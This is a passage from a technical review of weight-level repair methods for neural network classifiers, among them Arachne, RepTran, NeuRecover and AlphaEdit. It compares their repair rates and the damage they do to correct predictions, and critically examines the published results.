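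A repair can also change many weights and affect few inputs. *AlphaEdit* (2024) collects the features of protected inputs in a matrix *K*₀ and allows only changes Δ for which Δ*K*₀ = 0. The layer's output for those inputs then stays exactly the same, however many weights change.

In the worked example, using this rule to protect the correct input (1.8, 0, 2) gives a change of about (0.344, 0.312, −0.310). This patch alters all three weights and, with a length of 0.56, is larger than either earlier patch, but it has no effect on the protected input. The failure in the repair set gains 1, as required, and the third failure gains 0.31, just enough to correct it. The second failure gains only 0.38 and remains wrong, because the features that would have corrected it are also present in the protected input. Protecting correct inputs can therefore reduce the number of held-out failures that a patch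 corrects.

Protection also becomes harder as the number of protected inputs grows. With three features, protecting three inputs that point in independent directions rules out every change except zero. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) observe in *BetaEdit* that the protected features in real language models usually span the whole space too. *AlphaEdit* therefore has to ignore directions in which those features are weak, so each edit slightly disturbs the outputs for protected inputs. Liu and colleagues found that this disturbance kept growing over 2,000 successive edits to a model with 8 billion weights, and that it often exceeded the disturbance from an older method without the rule.

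Adding weights is another way to limit which inputs a repair affects. REASSURE, for example, keeps the existing weights unchanged and attaches small patch networks that are active almost exclusively near the failing input.

### What the linear account leaves out

The overlap gives the size of a gain. Whether that gain changes the answer also depends on how far the input was from a different answer. In the example, the correct input kept its answer because its gain of 0.72 was below its limit of 0.8. With a limit of 0.7, the full change would have made its answer wrong too.

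For weights in earlier layers, the calculation assumes that the same units stay on. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a network with a single input *x* and three ReLU units, one of which computes ReLU(*x* − 1) and adds the result to the output. Doubling its weight on *x* turns it into ReLU(2*x* − 1). At *x* = 1.5 the unit was already on, and the linear estimate, a gain of 1.5, is exact. At *x* = 0.75 the unit was off, so the estimate is zero. But the changed unit switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, and the output rises by 0.5. A patch can therefore affect inputs whose output did not depend on the changed weight before the repair.

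Their own method avoids this problem by keeping a copy of the original network, used only to determine which units are on. The output is then exactly linear in the weights of any one layer, and a standard solver can find the smallest repair. The drawback is that the repaired network's output can jump where a unit switches on or off. In the same small network, they set targets at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 1.5. Before the repair, the output at *x* = 1 is −1. After it, the output is close to −1.6 just below that point and −0.47 just above it, so the repair moves the outputs for two almost identical inputs in opposite directions.

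Changes in several layers also multiply each other. If an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, the output is 6. Raising both weights by 0.5 adds 2.75 to the output, compared with a linear estimate of 2.5. The difference is negligible for small changes but grows with their size, which is another reason to be careful with tight weight budgets that force a few weights to change a lot.

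In a deep network these effects accumulate between the edited layer and the answer. Verma and colleagues calculated how far each English edit fell short, at the edited layer, of what the other language required. They compared this shortfall with how much less the English edit raised the probability of the right answer than an edit in the other language did. The two were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

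## Testing the patch on unseen failures of the same kind

The overlap between two inputs explains how a patch can affect failures outside the repair set, but only an experiment can show how many of them it corrects. Several research groups have tested this with Arachne on failures that remained after ordinary training. When all the failures were of one kind, the patches often corrected more than half of the held-out ones. However, they seem to have done so largely by making the network give one answer more often and another less often.

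### How Arachne finds and changes weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes the first version of Arachne, which was limited to the last layer and chose weights only by their effect on failing inputs. The revised version by Sohn and colleagues searches all layers, also uses inputs that the network classifies correctly, and gives each weight two scores.

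One score, the gradient loss, measures how fast the network's error *L* changes when the weight *w* changes. Arachne computes it on the failing inputs and on an equally large random sample of correct ones:

gradient loss = |∂*L*/∂*w*| on failing inputs ÷ (1 + |∂*L*/∂*w*| on correct inputs)

The 1 prevents division by zero.

The other score, the forward impact, measures how much the weight contributes to the output. For a weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, Arachne multiplies the share of unit *j*'s input that arrives through this weight by unit *j*'s effect on the network's output. It again divides the value on failing inputs by one plus the value on correct inputs.

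Arachne keeps the weights on the Pareto front, which are those that no other weight exceeds on both gradient loss and impact. It doesn't add the two scores because a weight can have a high gradient loss and little impact, or the reverse. If four weights score (5, 1), (3, 4), (2, 3) and (1, 6), only the weight with (2, 3) drops out, because (3, 4) is higher on both scores. In one of the revised experiments, the front contained between 8 and 14 weights on average, depending on the network.

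Arachne then looks for new values by differential evolution, a kind of organized trial and error that needs no gradients. It starts with 100 candidate patches, each of which is a list of values for the selected weights. To challenge a candidate, it picks three others, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and computes

*v* = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂ − *x*₃)

where *F* is a random number between 0.5 and 1. Each weight takes its value from *v* with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeps its value from the old candidate. The new list replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and stops early after ten rounds without improvement. Arachne draws the starting values from a bell curve with the mean and spread of all the weights in the layer. A selected weight can therefore end up far from the value that training gave it.

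A fitness function decides which candidate is better:

fitness = (sum of *s* over correct inputs) + α × (sum of *s* over failing inputs)

The score *s* of an input is 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if it does not. A candidate patch therefore gets partial credit for lowering the loss on an input it still misclassifies, but none for making an already correct answer more confident. The number α sets the weight of repairing failures relative to preserving correct answers. At the default of α = 10, correcting one failure counts as much as preserving ten correct answers, if the losses are similar.

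### One kind of failure at a time

Sohn and colleagues tested the revised method on three small classifiers. One sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, one sorted pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes, and one recognized 43 German traffic signs. For each of the 30 most common confusions in each dataset, they gave Arachne the failures from half of the test images and counted failures of the same kind in the other half.

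The repair rates given earlier, 83% on seen failures and 71% on held-out ones, are for cats mistaken for dogs, the most common confusion in CIFAR-10. For shirts mistaken for T-shirts, the most common confusion in the clothing dataset, the rates were 75% and 59%. Over the ten most common confusions in each dataset, the held-out repair rate averaged about 58% for CIFAR-10, 56% for clothing and 49% for traffic signs.

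Across the 30 confusions, excluding three clothing and five traffic-sign confusions that Arachne could not repair even on the repair set, the held-out rate averaged 79% of the seen rate for CIFAR-10, 71% for clothing and 83% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign average means little because its standard deviation (105 percentage points) is larger than the average. Each half of the test images contained at most about 17 examples of any one traffic-sign confusion. Arachne corrected all 13 seen failures of one kind and none of another kind.

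For one traffic-sign confusion, the table of results lists −1 repaired images in the repair half and −2 in the other. A count of corrected images cannot be negative, so the table must record how far the number of confusions fell. A cat that the network mistook for a dog before the repair and for a frog afterwards would count as repaired, so the true repair rates may be somewhat lower.

Some of the remaining failures may not be worth correcting. When Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that classified the sentiment of tweets about airlines, the patches also reduced the targeted error on held-out tweets. The labellers had been confident about the tweets the patches corrected, but much less confident about those that stayed wrong.

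### Comparison with Apricot

Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with Apricot, the training-based method mentioned earlier. They used five classifiers with more capacity and targeted each one's three most common confusions. On average, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the held-out failures and Apricot corrected 10.2%. For the most common confusion, Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes, depending on the classifier, and Apricot took 1.5 to nearly 10 hours.

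The comparison is not quite even, because Apricot is designed to raise overall accuracy and Sohn and colleagues had to adapt it to single confusions. They cut its additional training from 20 passes through the data to five because it took so long, and ran it once per confusion, compared with 30 runs of Arachne. Apricot changed nothing on two of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers. On clothing and traffic signs, the two methods corrected similar numbers of targeted failures in most cases.

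Apricot did better on test accuracy, which it was designed to improve. Over the 15 repairs, test accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points with Arachne and rose by 0.2 with Apricot. On the third CIFAR-10 classifier, using Arachne to repair the most common confusion lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 74.4%, while using Apricot raised it to 78.7%.

When Sohn and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights that Arachne had selected, the number of targeted failures almost never changed. They suggest that the error varies too unevenly with these few weights for gradient steps to make progress, whereas differential evolution can make large jumps. Repairing the network with these weights therefore required a search that could change them substantially.

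### Mixed failures

Arachne did much worse when the failures were of many kinds. In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues picked a tenth of each network's failures at random and used Arachne to repair them together. It corrected 10.8% of these failures for CIFAR-10, 8.7% for clothing and 13.0% for traffic signs. Of all the failures in the test set, including those in the repair set, it corrected 7.4%, 4.2% and 6.9%. Without the repair set, the rate is about 7.0% for CIFAR-10 and 3.7% for clothing.

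The patches broke 3.1% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, and 0.7% of those in each of the traffic sign and clothing collections. Patching the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. On clothing, patching the weights Arachne selected corrected about 45 images and broke about 62, while patching random weights corrected about 22 and broke about 29. Arachne's fault localization had found weights with more influence, but its ratio of corrected to broken clothing images was no better than that of random selection.

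In a study by You and colleagues that kept the repair and test images strictly apart, correction rates for mixed failures were similarly low. Arachne corrected 12.7% of the held-out failures of a digit classifier and 5.4% of those of a CIFAR-10 classifier. For an ImageNet network with 249 layers and 1,000 classes, the rate was 0.34%, or about 24 of some 7,000 failures.

Mixed failures often need opposite changes. The two most common confusions in CIFAR-10 are cats taken for dogs and dogs taken for cats. A patch that raises the score for "cat" on both animals corrects some of the first kind but adds more of the second. If the repair set contains only cats taken for dogs, only the correctly classified dogs penalize raising that score, and at α = 10 each of them counts a tenth as much as a misclassified cat. Part of Arachne's success with single confusions might therefore come from the patched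 network answering "cat" more often.

### Gains for one class and losses for another

Sohn and colleagues varied α and recorded how accuracy on individual classes changed on the held-out half of the test images. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the most common confusions.

| Confusion | α | Class repaired | Class it was confused with | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
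| Cats taken for dogs | 1 | +5.7 | −3.8 | +1.0 |
| Cats taken for dogs | 10 | +40 | −37 | +1.5 |
| Shirts taken for T-shirts | 10 | +18.8 | −24.4 | −2.8 |

At α = 10, the patched network recognized about 200 more cats and about 185 fewer dogs in the held-out half, which contains about 500 images of each. Its average accuracy on the two animals rose by only 1.5 points. For shirts and T-shirts, average accuracy fell.

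A conservative search gained more correctly classified cats for each dog it lost. At α = 1, the patched network classified about 28 more cats correctly and about 19 fewer dogs. Raising α from 1 to 10 gained about 170 more cats but lost about 165 more dogs.

The number of cats misclassified as dogs fell by only 74 in the held-out half, so most of the 200 newly recognized cats must have previously been misclassified as frogs, deer or something else. This fits the earlier account of the last layer, in which raising a class's weights raises its score on every input that shares an active feature with the failure. The patch seems to have made the network more likely to answer "cat" in general, rather than better at telling cats from dogs.

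Such a patch still passes the usual test. It corrected 71% of held-out failures of the targeted kind, which it could not have done by memorizing the repair set. But the result would look much the same if the patch had only raised the output bias for "cat", a single number that moves the boundary between the two classes. Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with other ways of selecting weights, with Apricot and with fine-tuning, but not with a bias change, so we don't know how much of the 71% a bias change could achieve for the same damage.

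The first version of Arachne also corrected some unseen failures while breaking other predictions. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues stopped training a CIFAR-10 classifier early, at 70% test accuracy, and gave Arachne five training images of cats misclassified as dogs, along with 200 correctly classified images. On average over 30 runs, the patches changed about five weights and reduced this confusion by 21.3% in the test set. They corrected about 90 predictions for cat images and broke 6, but for dog images they corrected 13 and broke about 51. In the other eight classes, they corrected 3 and broke about 41. In total, they corrected 106 predictions and broke 98.

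Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images corrected more answers than Arachne did, but also made more correct answers wrong. It corrected the answers for 549 test images, 200 of them cats, and made 452 wrong across many classes. Its net gain was 97 images, compared with Arachne's 8, although the researchers helped it by using test accuracy to decide when to stop training. They concluded that Arachne changes a network by "shifting its internal priority" rather than by teaching it anything new.

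Even a patch computed from one failing image can generalize in this way. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to repair 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, one at a time, and kept the 15 successful patches. A patch computed from a horse misclassified as a car corrected over 30 images that Arachne had never seen, but the network then recognized fewer deer. Another, computed from a deer misclassified as a bird, lowered accuracy on many classes. After all 15 patches, accuracy on held-out images had fallen from 72.3% to 70.0%.

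Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) independently confirmed this trade-off in *NeuRecover*. They rebuilt the 2019 version of Arachne from its published description and used it to correct cats misclassified as dogs in three larger CIFAR-10 classifiers. In a separate test set, the patches corrected 33% to 49% of all misclassified cats but caused errors on 3.7% to 23.7% of all images previously classified correctly. In the classifier for which they show each class separately, the new errors were concentrated among dogs, and in the matching clothing classifier, among T-shirts.

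NeuRecover, the researchers' own method, avoids changing weights that helped the network improve late in training. In the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, it caused errors on at most 2.0% of the images previously classified correctly, but it corrected only 5% to 12% of the misclassified cats. It caused fewer new errors but also corrected far fewer old ones, and a smaller shift of the decision boundary would produce the same result.

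Engineers sometimes want to reduce errors in one class even if errors in another increase. Missing a stop sign, for example, is more dangerous than stopping at a speed-limit sign, and Sohn and colleagues present Arachne as a tool for such trade-offs. But a repair can cause more errors than it fixes. When Sohn's team repaired the classifier that was less accurate for women than for men, the error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, while the rate for men at least doubled, to 5.6%. In a held-out set of about 660 portraits, that means two or three more women classified correctly and about 15 more men classified wrongly.

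### RepTran and vision transformers

In July 2026, Ishimoto and colleagues tested whether this kind of repair works on a vision transformer, a larger and more modern type of image classifier. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward network, a pair of fully connected layers that has 4.7 million weights in this model. Their method, RepTran, repairs only the feed-forward network of the last block.

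RepTran multiplies each of Arachne's two scores for a weight by a score for the weight's unit. The unit's score is high if the unit is very active on the failing inputs and its activity varies differently on failing and correct inputs. RepTran then averages the two products for each weight, selects the 472 weights with the highest averages (0.01% of the feed-forward network) and searches for new values for them by differential evolution.

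The test used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet with 200. The researchers made 18 benchmarks, nine from each collection: three for the pairs of classes most often confused, three for the classes with the worst false positives and three for the classes with the worst false negatives. On average, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the held-out failures and broke 1.5% of the correct images. Arachne, which selected 11 weights on average, corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%. Changing 472 randomly chosen weights corrected 8.3% of the failures, and changing 11 corrected 0.5%.

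The average of 74.7% hides a large difference between the kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | RepTran, held-out repair rate | RepTran, break rate | Arachne, held-out repair rate | 472 random weights, held-out repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class pair | 87.6% | 0.8% | 27.1% | 12.6% |
| False negatives of a class | 88.8% | 2.6% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| False positives of a class | 47.6% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 3.9% |

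The failures in a class pair all have the same correct answer, as do the false negatives of one class, so raising the score of that answer could correct them all. The false positives of a class have many different correct answers, and lowering the score of the wrong class corrects one of them only if the true class has the next-highest score. We would therefore expect a lower repair rate for false positives if RepTran also worked largely by making one answer more or less common. The lower rate doesn't prove this, because failures with many different correct answers would be harder for any method to repair. Ishimoto and colleagues did not compare RepTran with a bias change either, and they don't report accuracy for individual classes.

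For the most commonly confused pair of CIFAR-100 classes, the repair set held 19 failures and the test set 21. RepTran corrected 20 of the 21, a held-out repair rate of 95.2%. It also broke 0.9% of the 9,118 test images that the model had classified correctly. That is about 82 images, or about four for each targeted failure it corrected. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so if the broken images all came from one of the confused classes, the patched model would misclassify most of that class. If they came from many classes, the patch changed more than the boundary between the two confused classes.

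The worst case was a Tiny-ImageNet class that the network often missed. RepTran corrected about 12 of 13 held-out failures, but it also made the network misclassify about 490 (5.7%) of the 8,634 images it had previously classified correctly.

The fitness function may explain why the search accepted so much damage. RepTran averages the scores of the correct inputs and the failing inputs separately. For the class pair above, the repair set contained 19 failures and roughly 9,000 correct images. Even at α = 1, correcting one failure therefore counts as much as preserving about 470 correct answers, or about 4,700 at the default of α = 10. Ishimoto and colleagues tried five values of α from 1 to 10 and found no detectable difference in repairs or damage. They conclude that α does not matter, but all five values weight a repair far more heavily than a preserved answer. In Arachne, which doesn't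 average the scores, the same range of values changed the results greatly.

### How many weights, and which ones

RepTran changed over 40 times as many weights as Arachne, so Ishimoto and colleagues also compared the methods under the same limit on the number of weights changed, at four different limits. For this they used ArachneW, their version of Arachne with an adjustable limit, which ranks weights by the average of Arachne's two scores.

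The score for each result is the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of correct images that stayed correct. It is 1 for a perfect patch and 0 for one that corrects nothing.

| Weights changed | CIFAR-100: RepTran | CIFAR-100: ArachneW | CIFAR-100: random | Tiny-ImageNet: RepTran | Tiny-ImageNet: ArachneW | Tiny-ImageNet: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
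| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

Most of RepTran's lead over Arachne came from changing more weights. With 472 weights each, RepTran and ArachneW were almost equal, and with 944 ArachneW was slightly ahead. The difference in their repair rates was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons, for CIFAR-100 with 11 weights. Changing more than 236 weights barely improved RepTran's results.

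The score is a poor guide to damage. If a patch corrects 80% of the failures, raising its break rate from 1% to 5% lowers the score only from 0.885 to 0.869. On the CIFAR-100 test set, that increase in the break rate would break about 365 more images. The small score gains at the largest budgets therefore don't show that those patches would be better to use.

Selecting weights by either method worked far better than choosing them at random. Even 944 random weights scored lower than 11 selected ones, though on CIFAR-100 they came close to ArachneW. Ishimoto and colleagues suggest that RepTran tends to pick weights with a strong influence on the output, which would also explain why it breaks more images than random selection. Their random control matches only the number of weights, not their influence, so it can't show that the selected weights caused the failures.

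RepTran and ArachneW achieved their similar results with largely different weights. The researchers measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights that both methods selected by the number that at least one of them selected. The median overlap over all configurations was 0.13, and the highest was 0.47. For two selections of 472 weights, an overlap of 0.13 means only about 109 in common. Many different sets of weights in this layer can evidently support an equally good patch.

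### Does fine-tuning overfit more?

Ishimoto and colleagues also compared RepTran with PRoViT, a repair method for vision transformers with three variants. The first writes the desired answers as linear constraints and uses a solver to find weights that meet them. The second fine-tunes the layer until it classifies the whole repair set correctly. The third fine-tunes for one pass, then uses the solver to fix the remaining failures. All three could change every weight in the feed-forward network that RepTran repairs.

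The fine-tuning variant was faster than RepTran in 17 of the 18 benchmarks, and usually took almost no time by comparison. Its repair rate on held-out failures was higher than RepTran's in 15 benchmarks, equal in one and lower in two, and averaged 10% higher in relative terms. Applying these differences to RepTran's rates gives an average of about 81%, compared with 74.7% for RepTran. In the class pair with 21 held-out failures, fine-tuning corrected all of them. The researchers say the variant was fast because it overfitted the repair set, which had as few as 14 failures, but overfitting should have made it correct fewer held-out failures than RepTran.

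The evidence given for overfitting is that fine-tuning made the model misclassify, on average, 20% more images it had previously classified correctly than RepTran did. Without two benchmarks, in which fine-tuning broke 145% and 218% more images, the average difference is close to zero. Fine-tuning broke fewer images than RepTran in 10 of the 18 benchmarks. Damage to correct images is also a different problem from failing to generalize to new failures, and there is no sign in the results that fine-tuning generalized worse.

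The variant that combines fine-tuning with a solver did better still. Its held-out repair rate was 5% higher than RepTran's on average and its break rate 20% lower, but it took 51% longer. Changing 472 weights instead of 4.7 million therefore didn't improve the repair rate or the break rate here, and only saved time compared with the variants that use a solver.

Ishimoto and colleagues nevertheless describe the combined variant as more destructive. They counted the test images that only one of the three methods broke in all five runs, and found 525 for the combined variant, 137 for RepTran and 81 for ArachneW. This count favours methods whose results vary from run to run. RepTran's random search may break different images each time, so that few are broken in all five runs. The break rate counts every broken image, and it was lower for the combined variant than for RepTran in 15 of the 18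 benchmarks.

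## Counting the damage to other inputs

Arachne and RepTran made some correct answers wrong while fixing failures, but so did fine-tuning. Researchers have to run many methods on the same networks and data to learn whether repairs that change few weights do more damage than other repairs. You et al. did this for 16 methods in a study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026.

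### Sixteen methods on five networks

You et al. found 36 repair methods and dropped 20, nearly all because they could not reproduce or adapt them. Of the remaining 16, six retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two repair a layer and eight repair single neurons. The five test networks range from an 8-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer ImageNet classifier. The other three are a two-class face classifier, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a classifier for CIFAR10S, a variant that mixes colour and greyscale photographs. The repair sets contained failures of every kind, and the repair rates below are for held-out failures.

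| Level of repair | Mean change in accuracy | Mean repair rate | Mean negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The accuracy changes are relative, so a loss of 1.01% lowers an accuracy of 90% to 89.1%. Whole-model methods corrected about twice as many failures as neuron-level methods and broke only slightly more inputs. Of the 63 combinations of method and network that worked, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the failures without losing accuracy, and 10 of those used whole-model methods.

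These averages leave out 17 of the 80 possible combinations. In 12 of the 17, the method could not run on the network. The other five were whole-model repairs that lowered accuracy by more than 10%: Editable Training on three networks, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. If each of these had lost exactly 10%, the whole-model average would fall from +0.17% to about −1.5%, below the neuron-level average. Leaving them out is reasonable, because an engineer would notice such a loss on the validation set and discard the patch, but it makes the whole-model methods look safer in the table than they would to someone trying one for the first time.

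Repairs also worked less well on larger networks, as Arachne's results on ImageNet suggested. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on the digit classifier to 2.62% on CIFAR10S. Size may not be the only reason, because a classifier with 1,000 classes can fail in many more ways than one with ten.

### Large steps and cautious steps

The neuron-level average combines methods that behave very differently. *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presented I-REPAIR, which does not need the original training data. It uses gradients to find weights that matter more to failing inputs than to correctly classified ones, then trains those weights. Henriksen and colleagues reported accuracy losses up to 90% smaller than those of rival methods. In the study by You and colleagues, however, I-REPAIR caused severe accuracy losses on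 four of the five networks and had a mean negative flip rate of 4.05%. That study used each method's recommended settings where possible, and those may not suit every network.

*Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced INNER, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then trains the worst ones so that their features for failing inputs resemble those for correct inputs. INNER's mean negative flip rate was about 3.9%. I-REPAIR and INNER account for about three quarters of the total accuracy that neuron-level methods lost. The other neuron-level methods lost roughly 0.4% on average, slightly less than the layer-level methods.

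GenMuNN and VeRe are much more conservative. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, GenMuNN ranks weights by their effect on predictions, makes small random changes to the suspicious ones, and keeps the best variants. It corrected nothing on four of the five networks, although it ran for 52 hours on CIFAR10S. *VeRe* (2024) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate how much repairing each neuron would help. It ran only on the CIFAR-10 classifier, where it corrected about four of 689 failures and broke about three of 4,311 correct predictions.

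On the digit classifier, which originally got 105 test images wrong and 4,895 right, the reported rates give these approximate counts:

| Method | Level | Corrected | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Whole model | 77 | 20 |
| HUDD | Whole model | 53 | 17 |
| DeepRepair | Whole model | 24 | 19 |
| Arachne | Neuron | 13 | 21 |
| INNER | Neuron | 23 | 89 |

HUDD groups failing inputs by what happens inside the network and retrains on representatives of each group. HUDD and Apricot can both change every weight, yet they broke no more images than Arachne and corrected several times as many. Changing more weights therefore does not necessarily cause more damage. The comparison is uneven, though, because Apricot took almost 14 hours and Arachne about a minute. Because You and colleagues also did not measure how many weights each patch changed or how far it moved them, their study can't separate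 the two effects.

Tokui and colleagues kept NeuRecover's rule for choosing weights but replaced its fitness function with Arachne's original one. NeuRecover's function scores the share of failures corrected and the share of correct answers preserved, while Arachne's uses raw counts. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, the patches found with NeuRecover's function corrected about 320 test images and broke about 330. Those found with Arachne's function corrected about 718 and broke about 1,514. Arachne's function gave a higher break rate in eight of nine networks, though only barely in one of those eight. The damage thus depended heavily on how strongly the search favoured repairs.

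The size of a change alone doesn't determine the damage either. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) tested repairs of flaws planted in networks that decide which clinical requests can go to automated planning. A language model edited the weights and removed all 16 flaws it had detected. Twelve of the 16 repairs caused no new errors in a search of about 20 million further requests per repair. Random edits that matched the repairs in number and size lowered overall accuracy to between 46% and 98%, and still left a mean error of 51% in the region of the planted flaw.

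Very large weights were still risky. Some of the affected networks sent every request to automated planning, including all those they should have escalated, and their accuracy fell to 24.8%. Fine-tuning repaired every network in all five runs and took 0.6 seconds per run, so targeted editing was not the only method that worked, even for these planted flaws.

### Many kinds of failure or one

You et al. repaired failures of every kind at once. Arachne had already done poorly at this task in experiments by Sohn et al. The ranking from You et al. may not hold for a repair that targets one kind of failure.

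Tokui and colleagues compared Arachne with retraining on both tasks. For mixed failures, retraining from scratch with the repair data added raised accuracy in all nine networks they had trained for ten passes through the data. Arachne raised it in one, by 0.03 percentage points. When the target was cats misclassified as dogs, the results on the three CIFAR-10 classifiers were less one-sided:

| Network | Arachne: misclassified cats corrected | Arachne: break rate | Retraining: misclassified cats corrected | Retraining: break rate |
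|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network | 37.6% | 6.5% | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| VGG16 | 33.2% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| VGG19 | 49.4% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 8.5% |

In the first two networks, Arachne corrected more of the cat images than retraining did and broke fewer correct classifications. Retraining still led to higher overall accuracy because it also corrected many other failures. An engineer who cares mainly about the cats could reasonably prefer Arachne in those two networks, but that choice would be hard to justify in VGG19, where Arachne broke almost a quarter of the correct classifications.

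Failures with a common cause may be easier to repair without much damage to other inputs. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* presents SHARPEN, which repairs selected neurons to remove backdoors, resist adversarial attacks or reduce unfairness. The accuracy loss is typically below 2%, which the paper calls negligible, although the average neuron-level repair in the study by You and colleagues lost only 1.01%. Unlike those repairs, SHARPEN can target whole behaviours, such as the response to a backdoor trigger. To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the faulty model with a clean one, which an engineer may not have.

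### Robustness and fairness

A patch can leave a network's answers on ordinary test images unchanged and still make those answers easier for an attacker to change. You and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause an error. Their formula for the attack success rate counts successful attacks only on inputs the network first got right, then divides by the number of all test inputs. By that formula the rate cannot exceed the network's accuracy, yet they report rates of about 80% for CIFAR10S classifiers that are right only about 65% of the time. The denominator they used must be smaller, and is probably the number of correctly classified inputs.

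Before repair, attacks succeeded on about 80% of digits. Apricot reduced that to 23% and Editable Training to 16%. INNER raised it to 99.7%, but made the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers somewhat harder to attack. HUDD did well on accuracy but made every network easier to attack.

Arachne had the worst overall robustness of the neuron-level methods and ranked among the bottom three of all methods on three datasets. You and colleagues suggest this might be because Arachne relies on particular failing inputs and could overfit to them. But I-REPAIR also learns from particular failing inputs, and it ranked among the top three for robustness on three datasets. They say I-REPAIR did well because it changes only weights that strongly affect the failures, but Arachne selects weights on much the same principle.

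Another possible explanation is that Arachne's fitness function gives no credit for making a correct answer more confident. The search can therefore move correct inputs closer to the decision boundary without lowering the fitness score, and a smaller attack is then enough to push them across. You et al. did not report how close these inputs were to the boundary, so this remains a guess.

To measure fairness, they compared how confidently a network gives the favourable answer to two groups, such as people of different races. They averaged the gap for inputs where that answer is right with the gap for inputs where it is wrong. INNER reduced this average by 33.66% on faces, a small absolute change from about 0.020 to 0.013, and by 8.23% on CIFAR10S, where the groups are colour and grey images. 3M-DNN, a layer-level method that searches for minimal changes, did worst, widening the gap by 44.06%.

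Most repairs affect fairness little, according to You and colleagues. But their measure concerns protected groups, so it could miss a repair that trades correct classifications of dogs for correct classifications of cats, as in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues count unequal accuracy across classes as a bias in itself, and designed INNER partly to avoid it.

### Choosing weights from the training history

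NeuRecover tries to prevent damage by choosing safer weights. Tokui and colleagues compare the network at the end of training with a copy saved one pass earlier. Some images were right in the earlier copy and are wrong now (regressed images), while others were wrong and are now right (improved images). NeuRecover selects weights that meet three conditions:

- they changed a lot between the two copies;
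- they matter greatly to the regressed images, both by gradient and by contribution to the output;
- they do not matter greatly to the improved images by both of these measures.

Suppose weights *a*, *b* and *c* matter to the regressed images, only *a* and *b* changed much, and *b* also matters to the improved images. NeuRecover then changes only *a*. It scores candidate patches on the correctly classified images with the largest errors, because those are probably closest to being misclassified.

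Tokui and colleagues tested the last condition by removing it and repairing mixed failures in the nine networks. In seven networks, the full method had a lower break rate than the version without the condition. It also corrected fewer failures in these networks, but ended with higher accuracy because the reduction in damage outweighed the lost corrections. In the other two, both small 8-layer networks, protecting the improved images increased the damage. Using the training history therefore seems to help in most cases, though less consistently than changing the fitness function.

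Even the full method raised accuracy in only two of the nine networks. It had a lower break rate than retraining in six, but corrected fewer failures in all nine. Tokui and colleagues still see a use for it where every new error has serious consequences. Retraining tends to correct many images and break many others, even within one class, so engineers who have reviewed the old failures for safety must review the new ones too.

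NeuRecover also requires copies of the network saved during training that differ enough to be informative. Tokui et al. stopped training after ten passes through the data, when one CIFAR-10 network still lost 734 correct answers and gained 907 in a single pass. You et al. had no saved copies of their ImageNet classifier, and their CIFAR10S copies differed too little for NeuRecover to identify any weights. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, NeuRecover corrected about 47 test images but caused about 68 that had been classified correctly to be misclassified.

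### Demanding no new errors

Some customers want a repair that breaks nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023) tried to provide one at the technology company Fujitsu, as they describe in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. Their network sorted car images into seven classes, and they used 10,186 images for training, validation, repair and testing. They targeted errors on partly hidden cars and on cars seen from the front or back. In a third experiment, front and back views were rare during training and became common later.

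The study used a simplified tool, NeuRecoverLite, because nobody had recorded the training history. The study therefore does not test NeuRecover's main idea, which relies on that history. NeuRecoverLite selects weights that matter for the images the network gets wrong and excludes those that matter for the images it gets right. Half of the candidate patches start from the original weights, which makes small changes more likely. An optional rule gives a candidate a score of zero if it makes the network fail on even one of the sampled images it previously got right.

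Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings by hand and ran each ten times. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid new errors on images the network had previously got right. For front and back views, they found settings that caused no such errors, with or without the shift in the data. But when they required no new errors on either the training or the test data, the patches corrected only one failure or none. Some of these patches left the weights almost unchanged.

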